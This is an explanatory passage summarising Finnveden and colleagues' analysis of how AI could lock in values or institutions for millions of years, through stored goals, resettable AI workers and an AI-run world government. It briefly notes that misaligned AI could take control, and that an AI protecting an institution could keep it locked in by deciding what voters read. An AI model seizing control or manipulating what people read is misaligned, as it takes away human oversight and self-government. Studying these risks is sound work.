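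- An institution could store detailed goals as digital minds, with many copies and automatic error correction, so that the goals would not change as they passed from one generation to the next.
- AI workers could carry out those goals without ageing or competing for succession. If some drifted from the original goals, the institution could reset them or consult fresh copies.
- If the institution already had unchallenged military and economic power, it could watch for rivals and keep backups against natural disasters.

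Past attempts at permanence failed for reasons that might no longer apply. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of gods other than Aten, but the old religion returned after his death. Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it. A world government run by AI would have neither mortal leaders nor foreign enemies.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up progress altogether. They claim only that such stability is feasible, and they assume that developers will learn to give AI systems the goals they intend. They expect that misaligned AI could take control instead if developers fail at that but keep building more capable AI.

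Even a 0.1% yearly risk of lock-in adds up to a 63% risk over a thousand years. A long reflection would therefore need strong protection that is itself very stable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution may be good if it resists all sources of change except the ones that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

A long reflection could also end without anyone deciding to end it. As people became surer of their values, they might make them a little harder to change each century, until change was practically impossible. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of lock-in does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a good objection. That difference is crucial for a society that wants to keep its values open. An institution that can change only through votes would formally be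 open to change, but it could still be locked in if the AI protecting it also decided what voters read.
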